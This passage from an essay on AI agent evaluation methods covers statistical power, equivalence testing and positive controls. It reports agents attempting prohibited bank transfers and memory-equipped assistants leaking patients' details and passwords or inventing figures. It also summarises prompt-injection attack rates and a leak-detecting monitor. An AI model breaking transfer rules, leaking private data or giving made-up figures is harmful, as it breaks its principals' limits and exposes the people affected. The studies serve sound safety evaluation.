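How far a defence can lower the attack success rate on AgentDyn also depends on the model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-4o, 20.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To show that a defence halves the rate, a team would need about 85 independent cases per arm with GPT-4o and about 360 with Claude. Li and colleagues concentrated on these older models because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack wording, and they describe their attacks as relatively weak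 against the latest models. Current models are therefore likely to leave even less room for a defence to improve security.

A benchmark can also be too hard for a model to show a difference. Llama 3.3 70B completed only six of the 60 tasks without a defence. Li and colleagues then tested it with DRIFT, a defence that restricts the agent according to an initial plan and checks any departures from it. Llama completed seven tasks with DRIFT, so the defence did not appear to reduce its performance. But GPT-4o dropped from 32 completed tasks to 18 with the same defence. Llama's count could not have fallen by that much because it started at six.

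### Two perfect records with different scores

Sometimes a different measure can reveal a difference on tasks that every agent passes. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SpaceAct*, tested ten models on 3D puzzles, such as guiding a block through holes in a series of walls. The models see only camera images and choose every movement, and the program stops a move when it causes a collision. Most solved puzzles receive a graded score between 40 and 100. If the reference solution has at least three actions, the score is

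40 + 60 × √(A*/A) × 0.88^C × (A*/T)^(1/4)

Here A* is the number of actions in the reference solution, A is the number the model used (not counting camera movements), C is the number of collisions and T is the number of turns. Neither ratio can exceed 1.

GPT-6 Astra solved one of the wall puzzles in 17 moves, three more than the reference solution, with one collision and over 71 turns. This would be a perfect result on a pass-or-fail measure, but the formula gives it about 72 points.

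Shi and colleagues repeated four kinds of puzzle with three seeds. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both solved all 12 puzzles, so there were no discordant pairs, and McNemar's test on success would give a p-value of 1. Their graded scores averaged 98.4 and 83.8. Claude led by 13.1, 14.9 and 15.7 points on the three seeds, and a paired t-test on these differences gives a p-value of about 0.003. (The researchers had rerun six kinds of puzzle but left out two because server errors had prevented some of Claude's runs from finishing, so the perfect records cover only the other four.)

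The graded score can also reflect a change in conditions that leaves the success rate the same. When the researchers rotated the track or target board out of line with the grid, the three strongest models still solved all six test cases, but their average score fell from 84.9 to 72.4 and collisions rose from 2.5 to 6.2 per run. A safety component that prevented collisions could be valuable in such a test even if it didn't increase the number of cases solved.

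Whether a gap in graded scores matters depends on what the score rewards. For a robot arm, a collision may damage something, while an extra turn may only take time. SpaceAct's designers combined collisions and turns into one score and chose how much each would count. A team that uses such a score should also report collisions and turns separately, because an added component could raise the total by saving turns while causing more collisions.

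Graded scores can have floors too. SpaceAct tested its agent with and without a note that the agent rewrites as it works. Kimi K3 scored only 0.7 with the note, so its score had little room to fall, and it scored 0.1 without it. Across the four weaker models in this test, removing the note lowered the average from 10.5 to 6.7, which is only 3.8 points but more than a third of their score. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 63.2 with the note and 63.4 without it on the same six puzzles. Those averages are in the middle of the scale, so a ceiling or floor is a less likely explanation for the tie, although 12 pairs of runs could easily miss a moderate effect.

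### Attempted and completed violations

An agent can also finish a test with no violations because something outside it blocked them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave agents a tool for moving money in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. The bank blocked prohibited transfers in one version of the test, and recorded them but let them go through in the other.

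When a request required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the environment stopped the rest. However, they say the 82% came from the version with blocking and the 41% from the version without it. If so, blocking cannot directly explain the gap, because nothing stopped the agent in the runs that produced the 41%.

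The numbers would fit the paper's explanation if both percentages referred to the same 100 runs, half with blocking and half without. Then the model could have attempted violations equally often in both versions, with 41 going through and 41 blocked. The paper gives 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 for this comparison in another, which is consistent with that reading but doesn't confirm it.

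In the version with blocking, Yu and colleagues assume that the bank detects every prohibited transfer, so no agent can complete a violation. When attempts are also counted, the violation rate on the same kind of request was 82% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for the smaller Mistral 7B. Counting only completed violations would give both models a rate of zero and hide this difference.

The right measure depends on whether the component acts before or after the agent chooses a command. A guardrail blocks a command after the agent has chosen it, so the agent may attempt violations equally often with and without the guardrail, and the benefit appears as fewer completed violations. A memory of past failures is supposed to change the agent's choice, so its benefit should appear as fewer attempted violations, even if another safeguard would have stopped them.

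The office agent's perfect record could be the result of the file server blocking the deletion of other people's files. An agent that tried to delete the colleague's contract would then get an error message, carry on tidying and pass the scenario. The plain agent might do this in every run and the agent with the memory in none, and both would still pass all 50. The team could check by counting blocked deletions in the server's log. A difference in how often the agents tried to delete the contract would matter if the team planned to use the agent on a server that allowed the deletion.

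## When does a benchmark measure memory?

A memory can raise the score only where the plain agent fails because it lacks information from earlier work. Harder scenarios would make the plain office agent fail more often, but a memory would not necessarily prevent those failures. If the agent fails because it misreads a spreadsheet, for example, notes about past deletions won't help.

### Three conditions

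A benchmark measures memory only if a later step depends on something the agent learned earlier. The later step must not restate that information, and the information must also be missing from the agent's context, the text the model receives as input at that step.

Suppose a colleague tells an office agent on Monday that the Archive folder holds the only copy of a contract, and on Thursday someone else asks the agent to tidy up. If the tidying never touches the Archive folder, Monday's message doesn't matter. If the file is named "only copy, keep", the agent can read the warning on Thursday. And if the software puts the whole week's messages into every prompt, an agent without the memory component sees Monday's message too. In all three cases the memory adds nothing useful that the agent would otherwise lack, so a tie between the agents with and without it is no evidence about how well the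 memory works.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that common agent benchmarks fail the last condition. In WebArena and SWE-bench, each task is a single session, and the whole history stays in the prompt as long as it fits. WebArena tasks take about 13 actions on average, and tasks in the simulated shop WebShop take about seven, so the agent rarely has to store anything for later.

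Other benchmarks do require earlier information but involve no actions. LoCoMo asks questions about long conversations between two people, and LongMemEval asks about a user's past chats with an assistant. They test whether a system can find a fact, but not whether an agent would use it when choosing what to do. Running separate tasks one after another doesn't solve the problem either. Evo-Memory does this with tasks from existing suites, none of which needs the result of an earlier one.

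He and colleagues built MemoryArena to meet all three conditions. Each task has about seven parts in separate sessions. In one task, the agent buys a camera body, and in the next session it must choose the highest-rated lens that fits. The second request doesn't name the camera, and the options include lenses for other brands. In a travel task, a woman joining a group trip says she can spend 150 dollars more than the cost of the first traveller's accommodation on the first day, but she doesn't give that price.

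For the web-search tasks, the researchers started with 830 difficult questions and removed those that an agent with a search tool could answer in one interaction. They split each remaining question into a chain of steps, such as finding people who finished a doctorate in 1989 and then asking which of "them" published a book in 2014. Human annotators discarded any chain in which a step needed information from a later step, which left 256 chains.

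Agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo completed few MemoryArena tasks. He et al. conclude that success on recall tests doesn't mean an agent can use memory to act. The low scores alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the tasks are also hard in other ways. Some require derivations in theoretical physics, which an agent could fail even with every earlier result available. A team can check whether memory is the obstacle by giving the agent the correct results of all earlier sessions. If it still fails, no memory component could have made it succeed, and the benchmark has a floor effect for that agent.

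Whether MemoryArena meets the condition about context also depends on how a team runs the plain agent. A task's record averages about 14,000 tokens for physics and 122,000 for web search, which many current models can read at once. If the software pastes all earlier sessions into each prompt, the plain agent already has everything a memory could retrieve, although a memory might still make the agent cheaper to run or the relevant facts easier to find.

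### What most memory systems are tested on

Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 systems that add memory to language models, released between early 2023 and April 2026. They counted 76 uses of a benchmark by a system, of which 29 were LoCoMo and 18 were LongMemEval, together 62%. Half of the systems used only one benchmark and reported no measure of speed or cost. Tests in which an agent has to act were rare.

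Their own experiments show how much the result depends on the plain agent's context. On LoCoMo, they compared nine or ten designs per model, including one that gave the model the full conversation. With all three models, only one memory beat the full conversation. With Qwen3-32B, the full conversation scored 0.669 out of 1, and the best memory, which stores people, things and their relations as a graph, scored 0.683. On LongMemEval, the same model scored 0.190 with the full history and 0.627 with the graph, probably because those histories were too long for it. Compared with an agent given the full history, most memories look useless or harmful on LoCoMo and very valuable on LongMemEval.

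Recall tests and action tests can also favour opposite settings. Huang and colleagues varied how many stored entries each memory retrieved. On LoCoMo, every memory they varied scored higher with 20 entries than with one. In the household text games of ALFWorld, retrieving more entries lowered the success rate. The best memory, which stored written strategies, lost about seven points when it retrieved five entries instead of one. Two simpler memories fell below the agent with no memory, which won 30 of the 134 games.

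They suggest a reason from measurements of attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. On LoCoMo, retrieving more entries raised the share of attention on the retrieved text, which contains the answers, from 5% to 66%. In ALFWorld that share rose from 34% to 44%, but there the model has to attend to the room it is in and the actions available. This explanation is tentative because the measurements cover one model and one memory, and the two retrieval experiments used different models. Still, a team that tuned its memory on LoCoMo would learn to retrieve many entries, and might then find that the memory doesn't help a working agent.

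### Questions about the agent's own experience

In LoCoMo, the agent answers questions about conversations it took no part in. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of what the agent itself did. The agent first plays a text adventure such as *Zork* or a visual survival game for up to 200 steps. A program then reads the game's internal records, writes about 80 questions on that playthrough and computes the correct answers. The same agent answers the questions using the memory it formed while playing.

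Li and colleagues compared three memory systems on questions about the order of events. With Qwen models on LoCoMo, the systems raised accuracy by 16.7 to 34.9 points over a model that had the history in its prompt. With Qwen3-32B in the text games, they lowered accuracy by 7.1 to 13.9 points.

The paper's explanation is that "temporal" means different things in the two benchmarks. In LoCoMo, the agent mostly has to find dated remarks from different conversations and put them in order, which suits a system that stores and retrieves facts. The game questions are about the order of individual steps. A typical one is whether the player's food level first fell below 7 before the player first collected wood. A memory that condenses many steps into a short note may lose that order, and a search may return one event without the other.

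The agent without a memory system answered with the complete log of its game in the prompt. The comparison therefore measures whether a condensed record works better than the complete one, not whether an agent with a memory does better than one that forgets. In a human study, people who had played a text game answered 23.2% of all questions correctly from memory, but 65.6% with the log.

The drop in temporal accuracy doesn't appear with every model, however.

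| Memory system | LoCoMo, Qwen models | Games, Qwen3-32B | Games, Qwen2.5-32B | Games, GPT-5.1 | First 50 steps, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +34.9 | −13.9 | −12.5 | −0.6 | +17.0 |
| LangMem | +16.7 | −7.1 | +2.3 | +16.0 | −0.5 |
| A-MEM | +31.8 | −11.6 | +5.0 | +8.6 | +0.2 |

The table shows how many points temporal accuracy changed when each memory replaced the full history. LangMem and A-MEM helped GPT-5.1 considerably. They should have hurt it too if condensed notes always blurred the order of steps. The last column is from a version with questions only about the first 50 steps of a game, where Qwen3-32B lost almost nothing with two of the memories and gained 17 points with the third.

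Some of this variation may be noise. Each of the 15 games has 80 questions in seven categories, an average of about 11 per category. If most temporal questions have yes-or-no answers, like the one about food and wood, guessing would score about 50%. People answering text-game questions from memory scored 49.1% on temporal questions but only 14.1% on simple factual ones, which is consistent with a yes-or-no format. Mem0's 50.8% with Qwen3-32B may then be no better than guessing.

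Testing an agent on its own experience also makes paired comparisons harder, because agents with different memories play differently and so face different questions. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second version that gave every method the same recorded games, played by GPT-4.1. With GPT-5.1 as the model, the agent without a memory system did relatively better on the recorded games, while LangMem and A-MEM did relatively better on games they had played themselves. A team that used only recorded games could therefore underestimate how much a memory system helps an agent that plays its own.

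### A clock that looked like memory

The opposite error is to credit memory with a gain that comes from something else. In the grid-world experiment used earlier to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs, the LSTM beat the MLP, which has no internal state, by 25 points. Remembering where the ball was could explain the gain, but so could the LSTM's size, about four times the MLP's, or its ability to count the steps since the start of the episode.

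Counting steps is useful because there is a 32-step limit and picking up the ball at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/32, which is 0.89 at step 4 and 0.21 at step 28. During training, an agent uses what it sees to estimate the reward it can still expect, then strengthens actions that turn out better than the estimate. An agent that cannot tell which step it is on has to use one estimate for the same view at steps 4 and 28, so it gets a poorer signal about which actions were good.

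To separate these explanations, Reveron-Fonseca trained eight versions of the agents. The final test used 64 new maps, and each trained agent played every map four times.

| Agent | Parameters | Told the time | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | no | 95.0% |
| Wide MLP | 11,399 | yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 11,495 | yes | 91.5% |
| Small MLP | 2,951 | yes | 90.7% |
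| MLP that sees its last four views | 11,381 | yes | 74.2% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 11,367 | no | 67.0% |
| Wide MLP | 11,401 | no | 65.1% |
| Small MLP | 2,919 | no | 61.9% |

The wide MLP has about as many parameters as the LSTM but no internal state, so it tests whether size explains the gap. It reached 65.1%, only slightly better than the small MLP. Adding a clock, a single extra input equal to the current step divided by 32, raised the wide MLP to 91.7%.

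Erasing the LSTM's state before every step leaves the network unchanged but stops it from carrying anything forward. This lowered success by 28 points, with a drop on all 20 seeds, so the LSTM does rely on its state. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the erased LSTM the time, it regained about 24 of those points, so the state had mostly contributed a count of steps.

The agent with the clock and a short memory of its last four views scored 17.5 points below the wide MLP with the clock alone. Extra information can slow learning, even though it should not make a task harder. The agent with memory also trained at a lower learning rate, chosen in a small preliminary search, and only five of its ten runs reached the 75% pass mark during training. A memory can therefore lower a score for reasons that have little to do with whether remembering is useful.

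On the ten seeds that all the agents shared, the small MLP and the LSTM were 34.1 points apart. Reveron-Fonseca moved from one to the other by adding one ingredient at a time:

- greater width added 3.2 points, or 9% of the gap
- the clock added 26.6 points, or 78%
- the remaining 4.3 points, or 13%, came from whatever else the LSTM's state provides

The shares depend slightly on the order in which the clock and the extra width are added. If the small MLP gets the clock first, the clock accounts for 28.8 points (84%) and width for 1.0 (3%), while the remainder stays at 13%.

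A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the step number from the LSTM's internal state, explained 84% of the variation in the step number, compared with 52% before training. A probe fitted to the current view alone explained none. These results show only that the LSTM's state contains the time. Agents without memory did better when they were told the time, which is stronger evidence that the time matters.

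Before training these agents, Reveron-Fonseca decided that the original explanation would be supported only if the LSTM beat the wide MLP with the clock by at least 15 points. The LSTM led by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0), which is statistically significant but far too small to explain the original gap. The lead could reflect memory of the map or just a more useful form of clock.

Counting steps is a kind of memory, since the LSTM carries forward information that is missing from its current view. But the environment can provide that information as a single number, and an agent without memory then does nearly as well. Reveron-Fonseca added the wide MLP without the clock after seeing some of the results, and the small MLP and erased LSTM with the clock after the main result. Adding conditions late is unlikely to explain gains of 24 to 29 points on all ten seeds. However, the experiment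 covered only one task and one training method. It also did not include a reward that ignores time, which might make the clock matter much less.

A language-model agent's memory can combine several effects in the same way. The office agent's notes describe particular past failures, but they also serve as a general reminder to be careful. If adding a fixed line such as "check before you delete anything" to the plain agent's prompt produces the same gain, the office agent didn't need to remember any particular failure to improve.

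### Harm that builds up with use

Memory can also make an agent less safe, and the harm may appear only after long use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in assistants that nobody was attacking. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

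Counting violations over time cannot show that memory caused them. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory. The messages covered January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse and its email became more sensitive.

They therefore kept the test messages fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions of an office's history, froze the memory, and gave the agent 40 test messages. Then they started again with the first 400 interactions and the same 40 messages, and so on. A baseline called NullMemory answered the same messages with the same model and settings but no retrieved notes. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the NullMemory reply was safe, and the unsafe content matched something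 the agent had retrieved.

The method also separates a risky retrieval from a violation. The retrieval is risky if it brings up something that doesn't belong in the reply, such as another patient's details, and the violation occurs if the agent uses it. A risky retrieval is thus a trigger in the sense used earlier, and

memory-induced violation rate = rate of risky retrieval × share of risky retrievals that lead to a violation

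Two memory components can both have a violation rate of zero for different reasons. One may never retrieve the wrong record, while the other retrieves it often and relies on the model to leave it out. The second could become unsafe when the team changes the model.

Risky retrievals can also warn of a violation before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that uses only the message, the retrieved notes and data about the retrieval. It caught 97% of violations in a simulated medical practice and 98% in a simulated university registrar's office, but its published scores imply that around half of its warnings were false.

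In these two offices, memory-induced violations generally became more common as the history grew. The rate reached 30% to 50% of test messages for memories that keep old material and search it broadly, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a memory limited to recent messages. Shuffling the history changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

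Summaries created another risk. In one case, the agent had stored two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure in neither original email.

These percentages are probably too high. Some test messages were chosen because they had caused violations in a pilot, though randomly chosen messages showed the same trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the replies was also too strict. When a person checked 855 pairs of replies, only 81 of the 161 violations that the model had attributed to memory were real. But by the person's labels, 177 of the replies with memory were unsafe, compared with 83 without it. Unlike the count of memory-induced violations, this comparison also accounts for violations that memory prevented.

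Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes raise the rate equally at every memory size and so cannot create the trend. This claim is doubtful for at least one kind of mistake. In 26 cases, the judge treated a person's own records as a leak of someone else's. The judge can make this mistake only if the memory already holds that person's records, which becomes more likely as the memory fills.

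A second experiment needed no judge, because the researchers planted unique strings as passwords and checked whether they turned up in the agents' replies, files or tool calls. The experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work on a developer's own computer and keep their memory in text files. The researchers gave the agents 20 tasks and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes to their memory. The agents exposed passwords more often with the added notes in all seven combinations of model and platform.

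GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw, or two of the 20 tasks, which is too few for a significant result in McNemar's test. The consistent direction across all seven combinations is better evidence, although they all used the same tasks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory dilutes safety instructions and that routine notes about configuration files make handling passwords seem normal. Testing notes of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as meeting times, could help separate these two explanations.

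Testing a new office assistant would miss the leaks between patients. With an empty memory, the assistant has nothing to retrieve and receives the same input as NullMemory, so any difference between them is noise. A benchmark that clears the memory after every task starts every task with the agent in this state. Filling the memory once before the test, as the office team did, covers only one stage of the agent's use. To find out how the agent will behave after six months, the team could save copies of its memory after 100, 500 and 2,000 ordinary tasks and run the same scenarios with each copy.

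## When does a null result show that a component makes no difference?

Suppose the office team writes new scenarios that the plain agent sometimes fails and that a memory could help with, and still finds no significant difference. The large p-value does not show that the memory makes no difference, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the memory has no effect. In a small experiment, even a large observed difference between the agents can give a large p-value. If large p-values counted as evidence of no difference, most of that evidence would come from the smallest experiments.

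Dai and Wang's test of written guardrails gave a null result for completed legitimate work, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3. A team that concluded from this that the guardrails don't reduce completed work could be losing 17 legitimate jobs in every 100.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the component changes the score by an amount that matters, and requires the data to contradict it. The team first fixes the equivalence margin, Δ, which is the largest difference that it would still treat as none. It then runs two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. One starts from the assumption that the component lowers the score by Δ or more, the other from the assumption that it raises the score by Δ or more. If g is the observed gap and SE its standard error, the data contradict both assumptions at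 the 5% level when

(g + Δ) / SE > 1.645 and (g − Δ) / SE < −1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, g ± 1.645 SE, to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction, and a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end.

For Dai and Wang's result, the 90% interval would run from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 1. With a margin of 5 points, the result does not show equivalence, because the data rule out a gain of 5 points but not a loss of 5, and a loss is what matters to users.

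The team has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. The right margin also depends on the baseline pass rate. A 2-point drop from 98% doubles the number of failures, while the same drop from 70% increases it by about 7%.

### A 2-point margin on 134 tasks

ALFWorld's standard set of 134 household games is a typical size for an agent benchmark. In a paired comparison, the difference on each task is 1, −1 or 0, and its square is 1 only for discordant pairs. If d is the share of discordant pairs, the standard error of the gap over n tasks is therefore

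SE = √( (d − g²) / n )

In the most favourable case, each arm wins equally often, so g is zero. The 90% interval is then ± 1.645 × √(d / 134), which fits inside 2 points only if d is below 2%, meaning at most two discordant tasks out of 134.

Two versions of an agent usually get different results more often than that. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared 46,354 answers that models gave with extra software around them to the same models' direct answers, and 14.8% had a different score. Huang and colleagues compared two memories on ALFWorld, and the results differed on 30 of the 134 games (22.4%).

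| Discordant pairs | 90% interval with 134 tasks and no observed gap | Tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | ± 2.0 points | 430 |
| 5% | ± 3.2 points | 1,070 |
| 14.8% | ± 5.5 points | 3,170 |
| 22.4% | ± 6.7 points | 4,790 |

The last column assumes a true difference of zero and uses n = 8.56 × d / Δ². With 14.8% discordance, 134 tasks would give good power only for a margin of about 10 points.

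The normal approximation behind these figures is poor when there are very few discordant pairs, and an exact calculation makes small effects even harder to rule out. Suppose a component produces a real gain of 2 points because the agent passes 2% of tasks that it would fail without the component, and no other results change. The chance that all 134 tasks end in ties is then 0.98¹³⁴, or 6.7%. This is above the test's 5% threshold, so even ties on all 134 tasks could not exclude a 2-point effect, and 149 ties would be needed.

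### Sixty thousand answers

Gringras had enough data to use a 2-point margin. The experiment tested whether safety scores measured on a model alone still hold when a scaffold organises several model calls around each question. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and the margin before collecting data, and chose 2 points as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision.

Six models, in their February 2026 versions, answered 2,617 questions in four configurations:

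- a direct call, in which the model answers once
- ReAct, in which the model can reason, call a simple tool and continue, for up to five rounds
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the first copy may revise it once
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls ("workers") answer the parts, and a final call (the "reducer") combines their answers

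The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether it refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

This produced 62,808 evaluations. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because a provider had served the wrong version of Gemini on the sycophancy questions, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

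Models gave safe answers to 75.9% of questions when answering directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. The 90% intervals for the change were −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, both well inside the 2-point margin. Gringras calculated these intervals by resampling whole questions, to allow for repeated answers to the same question. Neither interval includes zero, so both losses are statistically significant. Showing that a difference exists and is smaller than 2 points is more useful than a null result.

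With map-reduce, the safe rate fell by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) to 68.6%. This is about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

The averages conceal larger effects on single benchmarks:

| Change in safe answers, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2, equivalent | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6, equivalent | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5, equivalent | +6.7 |
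| Sycophancy | +0.3, equivalent | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | −0.8, equivalent | −0.8, equivalent | −7.3 |

Only four of the 12 separate comparisons meet the 2-point standard. The critic is the configuration most like an added safety component, and its average effect is small because its gains and losses nearly cancel. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions whose passage does not contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those whose passage does. With more BBQ questions in the set, the average would have fallen outside the margin.

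Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out. Map-reduce had a null result on average, changing the sycophancy score by less than half a point. But the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras called the critic's overall equivalence misleading. The equivalence result is well supported for the average over these models and this mix of questions, but a team that deploys one model for one purpose cannot rely on it.

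### How much of the loss came from the question format?

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions are multiple-choice, but the map-reduce workers rarely received the choices. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found the choices in half of the original questions but in only 8 of 423 worker inputs. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the reducer had to turn their answers into a choice.

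Gringras then added the choices to every worker's input and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with five models. Of the 1,000 answers in each configuration, 854 were safe with direct calls, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with map-reduce when the choices were restored. Restoring the choices recovered about 60% of the loss overall. The recovery was 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but there was no recovery for Llama 4.

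These figures don't show how much of the full 7.3-point loss came from format and how much from poorer reasoning. They cover only two of the four benchmarks, and the new worker prompts also told the model to consider the choices, which may have had its own effect.

Open-ended questions do not lower safety scores by themselves, either. In a separate experiment on matched questions, open-ended answers scored higher than multiple-choice answers by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. Some of each gap may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open-ended answers while a program checked the multiple-choice ones. The drop in BBQ and TruthfulQA scores under map-reduce is therefore more likely to come from the mismatch between what the workers answered and what the reducer had to choose.

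The earlier post concluded that the effect attributed to the scaffold was due to format. This conclusion relied partly on a test of a map-reduce version that gave every worker the whole question and barely changed the scores. Because that version never splits the question, it cannot show what splitting does, and the revised paper no longer makes the claim.

### What the experiment leaves out

All four benchmarks are sets of questions that a model can answer in one or a few calls. No agent edited files, spent money or worked through a long task in which an early mistake changed the later steps. The scaffolds had no memory and no access to outside information.

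Even the ReAct agent used a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with usable records, or 24%. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of its own prompt. The software called the model again only after it had used a tool, so in the other runs the model answered once, with some extra instructions. If the whole average loss of 0.8 points came from the runs with a tool call, the loss in those runs would be about 3 points, which is outside the margin. An agent that depends on its tools could therefore show a larger effect.

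Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the test. Without that model's results, the loss from map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer significant. Gringras recommends that another team repeat the experiment with software built using a different model.

### Could the test have found a difference?

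An equivalence test protects against having too few runs, but not against a benchmark on which no component could change the score. If both versions of the office agent passed 5,000 independent runs of scenarios that were too easy, the data would exclude any difference above 0.06 percentage points. The test would then find the two versions equivalent, even though the memory could not have improved the score on those scenarios.

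Medical researchers call the missing property assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The concept is central to E10, a guideline that the International Conference on Harmonisation endorsed in 2000 and the FDA published in 2001 as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*. It states that when a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug was ineffective or the trial was incapable of showing that it worked.

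Several of the causes the guideline lists have close counterparts in agent tests. Patients may not take the drug, just as an agent may ignore its notes. They may be taking another medicine that reduces the possible benefit, just as a file server may already block dangerous deletions. Some may not have the disease, just as some scenarios contain no real hazard. Others recover without treatment, so the drug cannot improve their outcome, which is a ceiling effect.

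The FDA guideline also points out that researchers who hope to show that a drug works have a strong reason to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make treatments look alike. Those who hope to show that two treatments are equivalent have less reason to avoid such mistakes. Random measurement error is an exception, since it widens the interval and makes equivalence harder to show. A developer who wants to show that a guardrail has no downside for users also has less reason to avoid mistakes that hide a difference, and could benefit from a checker that fails to detect lost work.

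The usual remedy is a positive control, a treatment already known to have an effect. In a three-arm trial, some patients receive the new drug, some a placebo and some the known drug. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect an effect and the new drug didn't show one. If neither beats the placebo, researchers learn little about the new drug.

Positive controls matter for safety claims as well. To show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect, a trial should ordinarily include a drug that does cause it. Heart safety tests do this for drugs that might lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the lower chambers contract and recover. A longer interval can lead to a dangerous rhythm. *The thorough QT/QTc study* (Darpo, 2010) describes the standard trial, which includes a placebo and a positive control and has enough power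 to exclude a lengthening of more than 10 milliseconds. The positive control shows that the trial could have detected the effect, and the 10 milliseconds serve as the margin.

Map-reduce played a similar role in Gringras's experiment, although Gringras did not include it for that purpose. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, which shows that the same questions and scoring could detect a loss of that size. This makes the small losses with ReAct and the critic more believable.

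### Positive controls for an agent

For the office agent, the simplest positive control is a third agent that gets the right warning in its prompt, such as "the Archive folder holds the only copy of the contract". If this agent passes no more scenarios than the plain one, the scenarios cannot show a benefit from memory. If it passes many more but the agent with memory does not, the team has good evidence that the memory didn't supply the right note or the agent didn't use it.

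A guardrail needs a different control, such as a rule in ordinary code that blocks the exact deletion the scenario is designed to provoke. The control should affect the same kind of behavior as the component, because a benchmark that detects blocked actions may still fail to detect better decisions.

Another option is to weaken the baseline, for example by removing its safety instructions or using a less careful model. A lower score would show that the benchmark can detect harm, but not that it can detect improvement, because a plain agent that already passes everything cannot score higher. To test for improvement, the team has to add the component to the weakened agent and see whether the score recovers. A recovery would show only that the component helps a weaker agent.

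If the control is a warning that raises the pass rate by 40 points, it shows that the benchmark can detect a gain of that size, but the benchmark could still miss the 5 points that a useful memory might add. The FDA guideline has a related rule for trials that aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The margin, which is how much worse the new treatment is allowed to be, must not exceed the smallest effect that the established treatment reliably has. If an expensive guardrail prevents violations in 5% of runs, a team that wants a cheaper replacement cannot allow a margin of more than 5 points, because a replacement that did nothing could then pass.

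Positive controls can also reveal faults in the test software. In a side experiment, Gringras found that models running in three commercial agent frameworks never chose "unknown" on BBQ questions. The test software had left the answer choices out of the prompt, which made the models look strongly biased. Any component meant to encourage "unknown" answers would have produced exactly the same scores as no component. Gringras found the fault by reading the raw prompts, but a control arm told to answer "unknown" would also have exposed it.

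A team can sometimes rely on past results instead of a new control arm. The guideline allows this if similar trials have regularly detected the known treatment's effect and the new trial closely follows their design. In agent research, such evidence goes out of date quickly, because a guardrail that clearly helped last year's model may have no failures left to prevent in this year's model.

### When a proper test costs too much

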